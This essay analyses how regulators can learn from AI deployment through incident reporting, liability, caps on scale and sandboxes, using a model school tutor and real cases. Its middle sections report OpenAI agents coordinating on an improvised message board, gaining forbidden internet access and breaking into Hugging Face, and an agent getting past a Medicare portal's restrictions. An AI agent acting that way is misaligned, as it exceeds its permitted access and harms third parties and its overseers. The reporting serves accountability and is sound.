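But this is weak evidence for learning by deploying. Anyone could have found out what Grok would do by uploading a photograph in private, and people had already misused earlier tools with this ability, mostly against women. Public use added scale and outrage, which moved politicians when years of evidence had not. It may have mattered that politicians were also victims. A German think tank listed fifty members of the European Parliament who appeared in deepfake pornography, and Grok had produced a picture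 of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini.

The AI Act already required the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year, but it did not require the Commission to propose a ban, however much abuse occurred. The scandal happened to break while lawmakers were hurrying to finish a bill, because it postponed duties on high-risk AI that would otherwise have begun in August 2026. Without that bill, the ban would probably have taken longer.

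Malaysia and Indonesia acted much faster, blocking Grok in January. Under pressure, xAI also moved faster, first restricting the feature to paying subscribers and later blocking it for everyone in places where such images were illegal, though researchers found ways around the restrictions. These steps were cruder than the European law, but they came while people were still making the images.

The new law bans providers from offering a system intended to make such images. The ban also covers general systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies only to realistic images that expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity, so it doesn't cover a fake picture of a minister in an ordinary bikini. The preamble protects testers who try to produce child abuse images to check a system, where national law gives them a defence. This could help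 companies find the fault before release next time.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. The findings had changed the law, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act, fifteen months after the deadline for doing so.

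### Permission that runs out

A ministry that wants to act on what it learns about the tutor should write down the decision before the first school opens an account. It should name a date and a person, as in "On 1 September, after the summer exams, the minister will decide whether to renew the licence", because "We will review the evidence" commits nobody to anything. The ministry also needs a trigger, such as pupils in schools with the tutor scoring a tenth of a standard deviation lower in an exam taken without it. Its contract with the supplier must allow it to end the service. Otherwise the minister, like the judge's experts in California, will only be able to make recommendations.

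If the evidence doesn't arrive, a drug with accelerated approval normally stays on sale until the FDA removes it, so a company with a weak product may gain from a slow trial. The ministry could reverse this default by making the licence expire unless someone shows that the tutor is safe.

The evaluation has some chance, m, of producing nothing by the end of the first period. If the tutor then stays in schools by default, the result is the same as being unable to withdraw it, so the 12% limit from that case also applies to m. If the licence expires instead, the plan is worth 0.13 − 0.63m, and the ministry can tolerate up to a 21% chance of learning nothing. Expiry also gives the supplier a reason to help finish the study, which should reduce m.

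Expiry has drawbacks. A good tutor's licence might lapse because a contractor lost the exam data, and officials who dread the disruption might renew every licence without checking the evidence. If the tutor's probability of harm were only 10%, letting the licence lapse for lack of evidence would lose an expected gain of 0.45. But at that probability, the tutor's benefits would have justified putting it in schools even if the ministry learned nothing from it. Expiry makes sense when the probability of harm is above 20%, because the ministry then allowed the tutor only for what it would learn, and has no reason to keep it in schools if it has learned nothing by the deadline.

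## Who receives the information

An expiry date gives the supplier a reason to produce evidence, but the minister can act only on evidence that reaches her. In Gans's model, the same planner deploys the tutor, sees the result and makes the next decision. In practice, the supplier sees the logs first, and the people who need the findings may work for a ministry, a rival company or a school system in another country.

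Suppose one period of full deployment shows the supplier whether the tutor is harmful, and the finding reaches the minister with probability s. If she hears nothing, she still puts the probability of harm at 30%, so she withdraws the tutor. The plan is then worth −0.5 + 0.63s, which is positive only if s exceeds 0.79. That is hard to achieve when a finding passes through several people. If teachers tell the supplier's support desk, the desk tells the engineers and the engineers tell the ministry, and each step works 90% of the time, the finding arrives only 73% of the time and the plan's value is negative.

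This treats good and bad findings as equally likely to go missing, although a supplier has far more reason to hide the bad ones. Suppose it always reports a safe tutor truthfully but reports a harmful one as safe with probability h. A minister who believes the reports will keep any tutor reported as safe, so the plan is worth 0.13 − 1.08h, which is negative once h exceeds 12%. If the supplier hides every harm, or makes the decision itself and continues whatever it finds, the plan is worth −0.95, the same as if schools could never give the tutor up.

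A wary minister could treat a supplier's silence as a sign of bad results. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately how this can force disclosure. If the minister knows that the supplier has a result, and can check whatever it shows her, a supplier with a good result will show it. Only suppliers with bad results stay silent, and she can withdraw their tutors. The argument fails when a supplier can plausibly claim that it never looked for a result, which gives it a reason not to look.

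### Why companies keep findings to themselves

A written finding that a product hurts people can become evidence in court, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. A detailed account of why a model failed can also show rivals how the company trained it. Publishing incidents can make the company that searches hardest for them look worse than its competitors. If two companies each have 100 serious incidents, and one finds 90 of them while the other finds 10, the more careful company will look nine times as dangerous. Companies volunteer some failures, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but they choose which ones and when.

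Sharing everything also has a drawback, because rivals who can learn from someone else's experiment would rather not run it themselves. Suppose two countries are considering the same tutor and each will see the other's results. A country that goes first gets 0.13, while one that waits and adopts the tutor only if it proves safe gets 0.63. Each prefers to wait, but if both do, neither learns anything. If they can't coordinate and each leaves its choice to chance, in equilibrium each goes first about 21% of the time, and there is a 63% chance that neither does. At a 35% probability of harm, the first country would lose 0.17 and the other would gain 0.59, so neither would run the experiment alone even though it would be worthwhile for the two together.

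Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris worked out a general version in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999). In their model, several players divide their time between a safe option with a known return and a risky one with an unknown average return, and all of them see one another's results. They experiment less than they would under a joint plan, because each counts only its own gain from the evidence. But a player may also keep experimenting longer than it would alone, hoping that a good result will persuade the others to join in and produce more evidence. This reduces the shortfall but does not eliminate it.

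Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a risky option that occasionally produces a success if it is good and never does if it is bad. A single success proves to everybody that the option is good, so no player gains by encouraging the others to gather more evidence. When all the players behave alike, they give up at the same level of pessimism as someone experimenting alone, and they experiment more slowly as they approach it. Players who take turns often enough can gather nearly as much evidence as they would under a joint plan, but they still gather it too slowly.

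AI companies do not seem reluctant to deploy, partly because being first brings customers, a benefit these models leave out. Free-riding is more likely to affect the work that turns a deployment into evidence, such as following up users for a year or paying for a comparison group. The company that runs such a study bears the cost and the embarrassment, while its rivals read the results for free. Keeping the results secret would solve that problem, but every company might then have to suffer the same accident to learn from it. This is a good argument for funding these studies with public money or a fund that all developers pay into.

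### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in a similar way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

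The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts can phone the sender for details before they remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. They put the anonymised report into a public database. If it describes an urgent hazard, they also alert whoever can fix it.

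The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and the person has a clean recent record. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots also have an unusually strong interest in the result because they fly in the aircraft themselves.

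The scheme receives around 100,000 reports a year. But because people choose whether to report, the number can't show how often anything happens.

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency independent of the FAA, investigates. It takes control of the flight recorders and can demand documents and testimony. The airline and manufacturer supply engineers, who know the aircraft best, but may not send lawyers or insurers. The board writes its conclusions without the companies, and plaintiffs can't use those conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The board can't fine anyone or make rules, but it publishes recommendations, and the government must answer those addressed to it within 90 days.

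Even this system can collect a warning that no one acts on. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found existing records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport since October 2021, including 85 that were very close.

AI developers could copy the separation between the people who collect reports and those who punish, but they would find it harder to reproduce the pilot's motives for reporting. An engineer who reports a dangerous model is usually exposing her employer, so she needs protection from the company more than from the regulator.

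### What Cruise left out

Driverless cars show what happens when a company reports on itself with fewer safeguards. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and tried to show them a video of the dragging, but a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. The staff didn't mention the dragging, though a law firm that Cruise later hired found that more than 100 employees had known about it before those meetings. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, also left it out.

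The omission of the dragging made the crash seem mainly the fault of a human driver who had fled. The dragging revealed a fault in software that ran on the whole fleet, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. A year later the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

An honest report can still be of little use to anyone except the agency that receives it. The June 2025 version of NHTSA's reporting order lets a company ask the agency to keep three details confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In 2025 Tesla had the accounts of its robotaxi crashes in Texas withheld, while Waymo left its own public. The insurance researchers who compared Waymo with human drivers needed those accounts to separate real crashes from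 trivial bumps, so they couldn't do the same for a company that withholds them.

### The Hugging Face incident

By 2026 AI companies were holding information about accidents that had happened to other people. In the Hugging Face incident that July, Mission Local reports, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found an improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. The technical report that OpenAI published in August makes it possible to trace who knew what:

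| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent had used the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a cybersecurity test were using a software store as a message board and a route through the network |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of the software store |
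| 6 July | JFrog, which makes the software | Its product had a serious flaw |
| 16 July | The public | Somebody had broken into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's agents were involved |

The first failure to share information happened inside OpenAI. On 27 June the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI took the software store offline and repaired it, but the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know how important the message board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face by 11 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

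Hugging Face then disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found while investigating a separate alert. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker only by comparing what they had found.

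OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend a total of six days at its offices, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. This is much more access than most companies have allowed. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out the weeks in which staff had seen the warnings, so for that period the public has only OpenAI's own account.

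An airline can't choose which week the NTSB will study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks a thorough inquiry into AI agents would need. Investigators would run the models themselves to try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This would take far longer than six days, and METR suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts first.

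### The Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not notice that somebody had broken in. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the restrictions on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read files that weren't public and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

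Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show how long the news took to travel (the dates are in Australian time):

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 29 |
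| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 19 September | 9 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of test and training runs. It began the review after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching, because Australia might never have found out otherwise.

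The 29 days that followed are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what it had found, but it had told JFrog about a flaw on 6 July, within about a day of discovering the damage. OpenAI needed that flaw repaired because JFrog's software was running inside its own network, and it had no such reason to hurry for a statistics website in another country.

OpenAI eventually wrote to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours, then spent days checking it before telling senior officials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would also look into why its own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). To receive prompt warnings, a government needs an address for them and staff who check it every day, including weekends.

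Ministers called the harm minor, but they ordered a review and asked for the data to be moved to a safer site, both of which they could have done in June. The case has also strengthened their argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

### What developers have to report

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, which is close to the argument for deploying in order to learn. The law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

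Few events qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and loss of control that causes death or injury. A fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

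The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and a Californian official said at a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI, which studies the law on AI, thinks that parts of the law's fourth definition might fit the attack, but is much less sure that all of it does. The law may therefore not have covered the attack, even though it was meant to collect evidence of such accidents.

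New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require faster reporting. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and again 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the clock starts when a company either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. This makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by putting off its determination. But Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the final text brought some key definitions into line with California's, and the shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition.

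The European Union's AI Act requires reports of a wider range of incidents. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. Serious incidents include deaths, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. A voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers two to 15 days to make a first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It's unclear whether these rules cover the Hugging Face attack, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and an internal prototype did most of the damage.

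| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | In force | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days | 72 hours |
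| What the public sees | No routine publication of reports | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Annual summary |

Deadlines have a limited effect. If New York's deadline had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, it would have expired on 15 August, and California's on 27 August. But of the 83 days before OpenAI's email, 54 had passed by the time its security team recorded the breach. A deadline that starts with discovery can't shorten that part, and may even reward a company for not looking. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for attacks on outsiders. This would address the longest part of the delay. Under the state laws, reports also go to state officials, but the victims need to know first, and in this case they were in Canberra.

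Much of this information will stay private even when the laws work as intended. Large developers must give California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, usually every three months, and New York will require the same. The public won't see these summaries. California's incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies. California's annual summary must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, New York's annual report will also recommend changes to the law.

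Confidentiality can make people more candid, as it does in aviation. But NASA publishes the individual reports after removing the names, so a pilot at one airline can read about a mistake at another. Anonymity would be harder to preserve with AI, since only a few companies build the largest models and readers could often identify the one responsible from a detailed account. Publishing individual reports might still be worthwhile, because a rival's engineers would learn almost nothing about what to check from an annual total.

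None of these laws fits the tutor well. Suppose the supplier's data show that pupils who use it score a tenth of a standard deviation lower in exams. Nobody has died, no system has failed, and the harm did not occur on a particular day. The EU treats software that assesses pupils as high-risk, and will require its providers to report serious incidents once the postponed duties begin in December 2027. Even then, slightly worse exam results would probably not count as a serious incident. A ministry that wants to hear about such results should have its contract require the supplier to report them and give the ministry the right to see the data.

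### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some findings secret. Criminals could use a description of how an agent broke into a server to do the same. The danger is greater when nobody can fix the problem quickly, as with a prompt that gets past the filters of several companies' models, or a finding about how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

But secrecy can also help attackers. From 12 August to 10 September, the people who could fix a security hole in the Medicare portal didn't know about it, although OpenAI did, so anyone else who found it could have used it. Telling the portal's owner immediately would not have helped criminals.

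Security researchers have long reported a flaw immediately to whoever can repair it, and published the details once a repair exists or a deadline has passed. OpenAI did much the same with JFrog, reporting the flaws privately and helping to check the repairs before it published its technical report. For AI incidents, a regulator could receive an outline at the same time as the victim, and the exact method later through a secure channel.

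Information about weaknesses that nobody can repair should go to fewer recipients. Since 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have had an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. A member can therefore warn its rivals without informing the public, but companies outside the group don't receive the warning, and regulators cannot tell what the members chose not to share.

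None of this justifies withholding the date a company told the victim, or a count of a model's mistakes, which Anthropic left out of its update on Project Glasswing. If companies published such counts along with the number of sessions they had checked, outsiders could calculate a failure rate and see whether it was falling.

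## Setting the pace when the deployer does not bear the harm

A supplier that shared everything it learned could still put the tutor into too many schools too soon. Unlike the planner in Gans's model, who counts all the harm, a company counts only the part that reaches it through lawsuits, lost customers or the consciences of its staff.

Suppose the supplier collects the tutor's whole benefit in fees and bears half of its harm. It reports every result truthfully and withdraws a tutor that proves harmful. At a 30% probability of harm, it compares releasing the tutor everywhere with the closely monitored pilot from earlier sections:

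| First-period release | Value to the supplier | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Every school | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| A tenth of schools, with an 80% chance of detecting harm | 0.57 | 0.36 |

The supplier chooses the full release because a pilot would cost it a period of fees, while most of the benefit of caution would go to other people. It prefers releasing the tutor everywhere to not releasing it as long as the probability of harm is no more than 56%, compared with the planner's limit of 32%.

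If the supplier bears less than a fifth of the harm, it will keep selling a tutor that everybody knows is harmful, because the fees exceed its share of the harm. Publishing the evidence then helps only if somebody else can stop the sales.

Customers often discipline a company by refusing to pay for a bad product, but they have to notice that it is bad. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) distinguish harm to outsiders from "internalities", in which a product leads its own users to act against their interests. An example would be pupils who enjoy the tutor but learn less from it. Their parents will still pay the full price, so the supplier has even less reason to hold back.

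### Liability and compulsory trials

One remedy is to make the supplier pay for all the damage. If it also agrees with the ministry about the probability of harm, it will choose the pilot without being ordered to. In a 2023 model by Guerreiro and colleagues, full liability is likewise enough to align a developer's choices with society's.

But a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose damages are capped at the supplier's revenue in the same period. If a harmful tutor does 5 in damage, the supplier pays at most 1, which is what it earned. The supplier therefore expects a first-period profit at any probability of harm below 100%, even 90%.

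The limit matters less once the supplier knows whether the tutor is harmful. If it is, the supplier knows that it will lose all its revenue to damages, so it has no reason to continue. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended a compulsory trial on a small group, after which developers could release their systems without approval but would be liable for harm.

This depends on their assumption that even a tiny trial reveals the harm completely. If a pilot in a tenth of schools catches only a tenth of harms, the planner would keep the tutor out even if the pilot found no harm. A supplier with limited liability would expand, and the whole plan would be worth −0.39. Unless the trial is very good at detecting harm, the ministry also needs the power to refuse.

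The economists added that compulsory trials have little downside because they take up a small part of a product's life. That is less true of AI models. If a developer replaces a model after nine months, a three-month trial takes up a third of its life.

### When the company honestly disagrees

In a revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider developers who are more optimistic than the regulator and whose beliefs the regulator can't observe. Liability fails in this case even if the company could pay every claim. If the supplier sincerely puts the probability of harm at 5%, it expects to pay 0.25 in first-period damages, while the ministry would expect 1.5, so the supplier releases the tutor everywhere.

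The ministry could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. The supplier's optimism would then no longer reduce what it expects to pay for harm, but it would still raise what it expects to earn. At a 35% probability of harm, the charge for full release would be 1.75, and the plan would lose about 0.17 overall. The supplier would still pay and go ahead, expecting to gain about 0.1, because it is almost certain that the tutor will prove safe and earn money in the second period. To prevent this, the ministry would have to charge optimistic suppliers more, which would give every supplier a reason to feign pessimism.

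The economists propose a two-stage mechanism. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or only a trial with a limited number of users. It then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because any developer more optimistic than the regulator will expand up to the limit.

They also calculate the best size of the trial. If a trial covering a share x of users settles the question with probability x^α, and only full release is certain to settle it, the best share is:

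x = (αΛ)^(1/(1 − α))

Here Λ is the value of settling the question divided by the expected first-period loss from full release. For the tutor at a 30% probability of harm, it is 0.63 / 0.5 = 1.26. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evidence depends on scale. Better measurement lowers α and so justifies a smaller trial. The best trial covers about 40% of schools at α = 0.5 and about 10% at α = 0.1, where it still has a 79% chance of settling the question.

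The 2023 and 2026 versions disagree about whether such approval is enough. In the 2023 version it isn't, because the developer also chooses how novel a system to build, and a regulator that can only accept or reject the finished system leaves the developer free to aim for something too risky. The 2026 version, in which approval is enough, takes the system as already built. Real developers choose what to build and may also be too optimistic about it, but neither version covers both.

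The later paper also judges every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so the mechanism protects the public from an overconfident company but not from an overcautious ministry. If the ministry is right about the tutor, insisting on the closely monitored pilot leaves society 0.23 better off than full release would. If the supplier's 5% estimate is right, the pilot leaves society 0.71 worse off.

### A limit on growth

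A single trial and decision suit a product that can be tested once. For a technology that keeps spreading, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the scale a company may reach and revises the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, evidence comes from both use and the passage of time, and increases in scale are irreversible.

The tutor can illustrate this. Suppose schools that adopt it can't give it up, and the probability of harm is 22%. As before, the chance that use will reveal a harm equals the share of schools using the tutor. There is also a 20% chance that research abroad will expose a harmful tutor before the second period, whatever happens at home. A ministry in full control would start with about 30% of schools, so it sets these caps:

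| Period | Evidence so far | Cap on schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 30% |
| 2 | No harm found | 100% |
| 2 | Harm found | 30% |

A supplier that bears half the harm would have put the tutor in every school at once, which is worth −0.19 to society. With the cap, the plan is worth +0.12. If research abroad had at least a 44% chance of exposing a harmful tutor, the first cap would be zero, because the ministry would learn enough by waiting.

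Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap of this kind gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately, or how much of the harm the company will take into account. In the worst case the company knows nothing extra, and no rule can do better than the ministry would by running the tutor itself, so no rule can guarantee more than 0.12 here.

The harder half of the proof shows that the cap never does worse than this. A company that grows up to the cap does exactly what the ministry would have done. If it stops earlier, though free to keep growing, the news that stopped it is bad enough that society would want to stop too, because the company is more willing than society to take risks. If the supplier's private tests catch half of all harmful tutors and it keeps those off the market, the value of the plan rises to about 0.53.

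The ministry gets that extra gain only if the supplier loses something when the tutor is harmful, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume. A supplier that profits either way will always deploy up to the cap, so the ministry still gets its 0.12 but gains nothing from the supplier's private knowledge.

Their second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep its word. A ministry might threaten to ban the tutor forever after one broken rule, but the supplier may doubt that it would do so in a year when the tutor looks safe. A speed limit needs no such threat, because each cap is the one the ministry would choose at that point anyway. When scale rises in distinct steps, a speed limit is the only rule that offers the full guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it.

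A tax on growth is a poor substitute for a strict cap. *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by the same economists, shows how a period without harm can make a company just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. If the possible harm is rare and extreme, the company can continue until the disaster happens. A strict cap prevents this, provided the regulator raises the cap only on its own evidence and not because the company has grown more confident.

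### What the models leave out

Schools are easy to count, but the "scale" of a general-purpose AI model is much harder to define. It could mean the number of users, the number of copies running at once, the hours they work without supervision or the computer systems they can reach. The prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers, so a cap on customers would not have restricted it. A company can also keep its number of users constant and replace the model with a far more capable one. A regulator would have to choose a measure for each harm. For cyberattacks, it could be the number of agents with network access.

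A regulator can adjust a cap only in response to what it knows. Suppose a cap let use double every month unless the regulator heard of harm. In the 83 days between the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal and OpenAI's email about it, use could have grown more than sixfold. Keeping the cap fixed until there is good evidence would be safer, but it would delay a good product whenever officials were slow to read the results.

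Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. Judgements about pace can also quickly become outdated. In June 2026, they wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seemed premature, partly because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, but the following month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

These models also include only one regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that countries can regulate independently when the harm stays within their borders, but generally need to cooperate when one country's use of a system hurts people in another. A tutor that teaches badly mostly harms the country that adopted it. The agent that entered the Medicare portal belonged to a Californian company, so an Australian cap on releases would not have applied to it.

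### Europe's regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from particular rules. Britain's financial regulator introduced the idea in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have since adopted it. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox.

Mondaq's *Measures In Support Of Innovation In The European Union's AI Act* sets out the terms. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which may include testing in real conditions. The authority supervises the work, can suspend it if nobody can adequately reduce a serious risk, and writes an exit report on the results. The company remains liable for damage to third parties, but it won't be fined under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

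Europe's approach resembles the two-stage mechanism of Guerreiro and colleagues less closely than they think. Their mechanism requires a trial whenever the risk is uncertain enough, and makes wider release depend on the result. Joining a European sandbox is voluntary, so a company that expects awkward findings can stay out and sell its product by the ordinary route. The exit report mainly helps a company show that it complies with the Act. The sandboxes also cater particularly to small firms, few of which could expose millions of people to a risk within a week.

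Most of the EU's national AI sandboxes don't exist yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline for setting them up from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* adds that the AI Office may set up a sandbox for the whole Union.

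The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox when negotiators agreed on the delay in May. That count may have been out of date, because the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) gives the same figure for August 2025, when Spain's was running and five other countries were working on theirs. *Unlocking Innovation* also counts Denmark's as operational. The Czech standards agency planned to open one in August 2026, according to Lupa.cz's *V Česku bude možné už letos testovat umělou inteligenci bez hrozby pokut*.

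The published results are thin. Spain and the European Commission started a pilot in October 2022 and presented first findings in the second half of 2023. *Regulatory Sandbox*, an article in the German trade press, says other countries had hardly benefited from the findings. Spain's AI agency has since published guides to complying with the Act. The guides may help companies, but they don't show how often a system harmed people during a trial. The Act lets an authority publish an exit report only if the company agrees, although the public should at least see summaries of the authorities' annual reports.

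European Digital Innovation Hubs' *AI regulatory sandboxes* lists providing insights for better legislation as one official purpose of the sandboxes. Yet a sandbox that opens on the new deadline will have only four months before the Act's main duties for high-risk systems begin. It may also take very few projects. Norway's data protection authority had 25 applicants for four places when it opened its AI sandbox, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Regulatory Sandboxes are Gaining Traction with European Data Protection Authorities* (2021). Officials can learn from four projects how a law applies in practice, but four are too few to estimate how often a rare harm occurs.

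EU governments have also agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that the principles call for procedures to end harmful experiments and for guidance on collecting and analysing results. They are only a recommendation, but they cover what a sandbox would need to produce evidence and not just advice.

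### If rivals will deploy anyway

A company facing any of these limits can object that its rivals will deploy anyway. If so, holding back prevents less harm than it seems to. But the company's own release also provides less new information, because the rivals' releases will reveal much of the same thing.

Suppose schools can withdraw the tutor again and the probability of harm is 30%. A rival will put an equivalent tutor into 90% of schools whatever the supplier does, and everyone will see the results. The two tutors are either both harmful or both safe. The supplier decides only whether to serve the remaining tenth:

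| Effect of the supplier's release | No rival | Rival in 90% of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Extra first-period loss | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Extra value of information | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Net gain | 0.13 | 0.06 |

If the ministry watches the rival's schools closely enough to settle the question there, the supplier's release adds a loss of 0.05 and no information. A company therefore can't consistently argue both that its release does no extra harm because others would have released anyway, and that the world needs its release for the evidence.

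There is one good exception. If the rival hides its logs and the supplier publishes its own, the supplier could take over schools that the rival would have served, adding little harm and a lot of information. A company that makes this argument should be able to show what it measures and publishes that its rivals don't. It must also be replacing use of the rival's product, not adding to it. If its release brings in new schools or pushes the rival to release sooner, the company is responsible for some of the resulting harm. In Mowshowitz's account, the release of ChatGPT set off spending across the industry, so a company should not assume that its rivals' plans are fixed.

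Sometimes rivals will deploy anyway only because each of them argues that the others will. Two suppliers might each prefer that both run pilots, yet each releases early because it correctly expects the other to. An agreement to run pilots would leave both better off.

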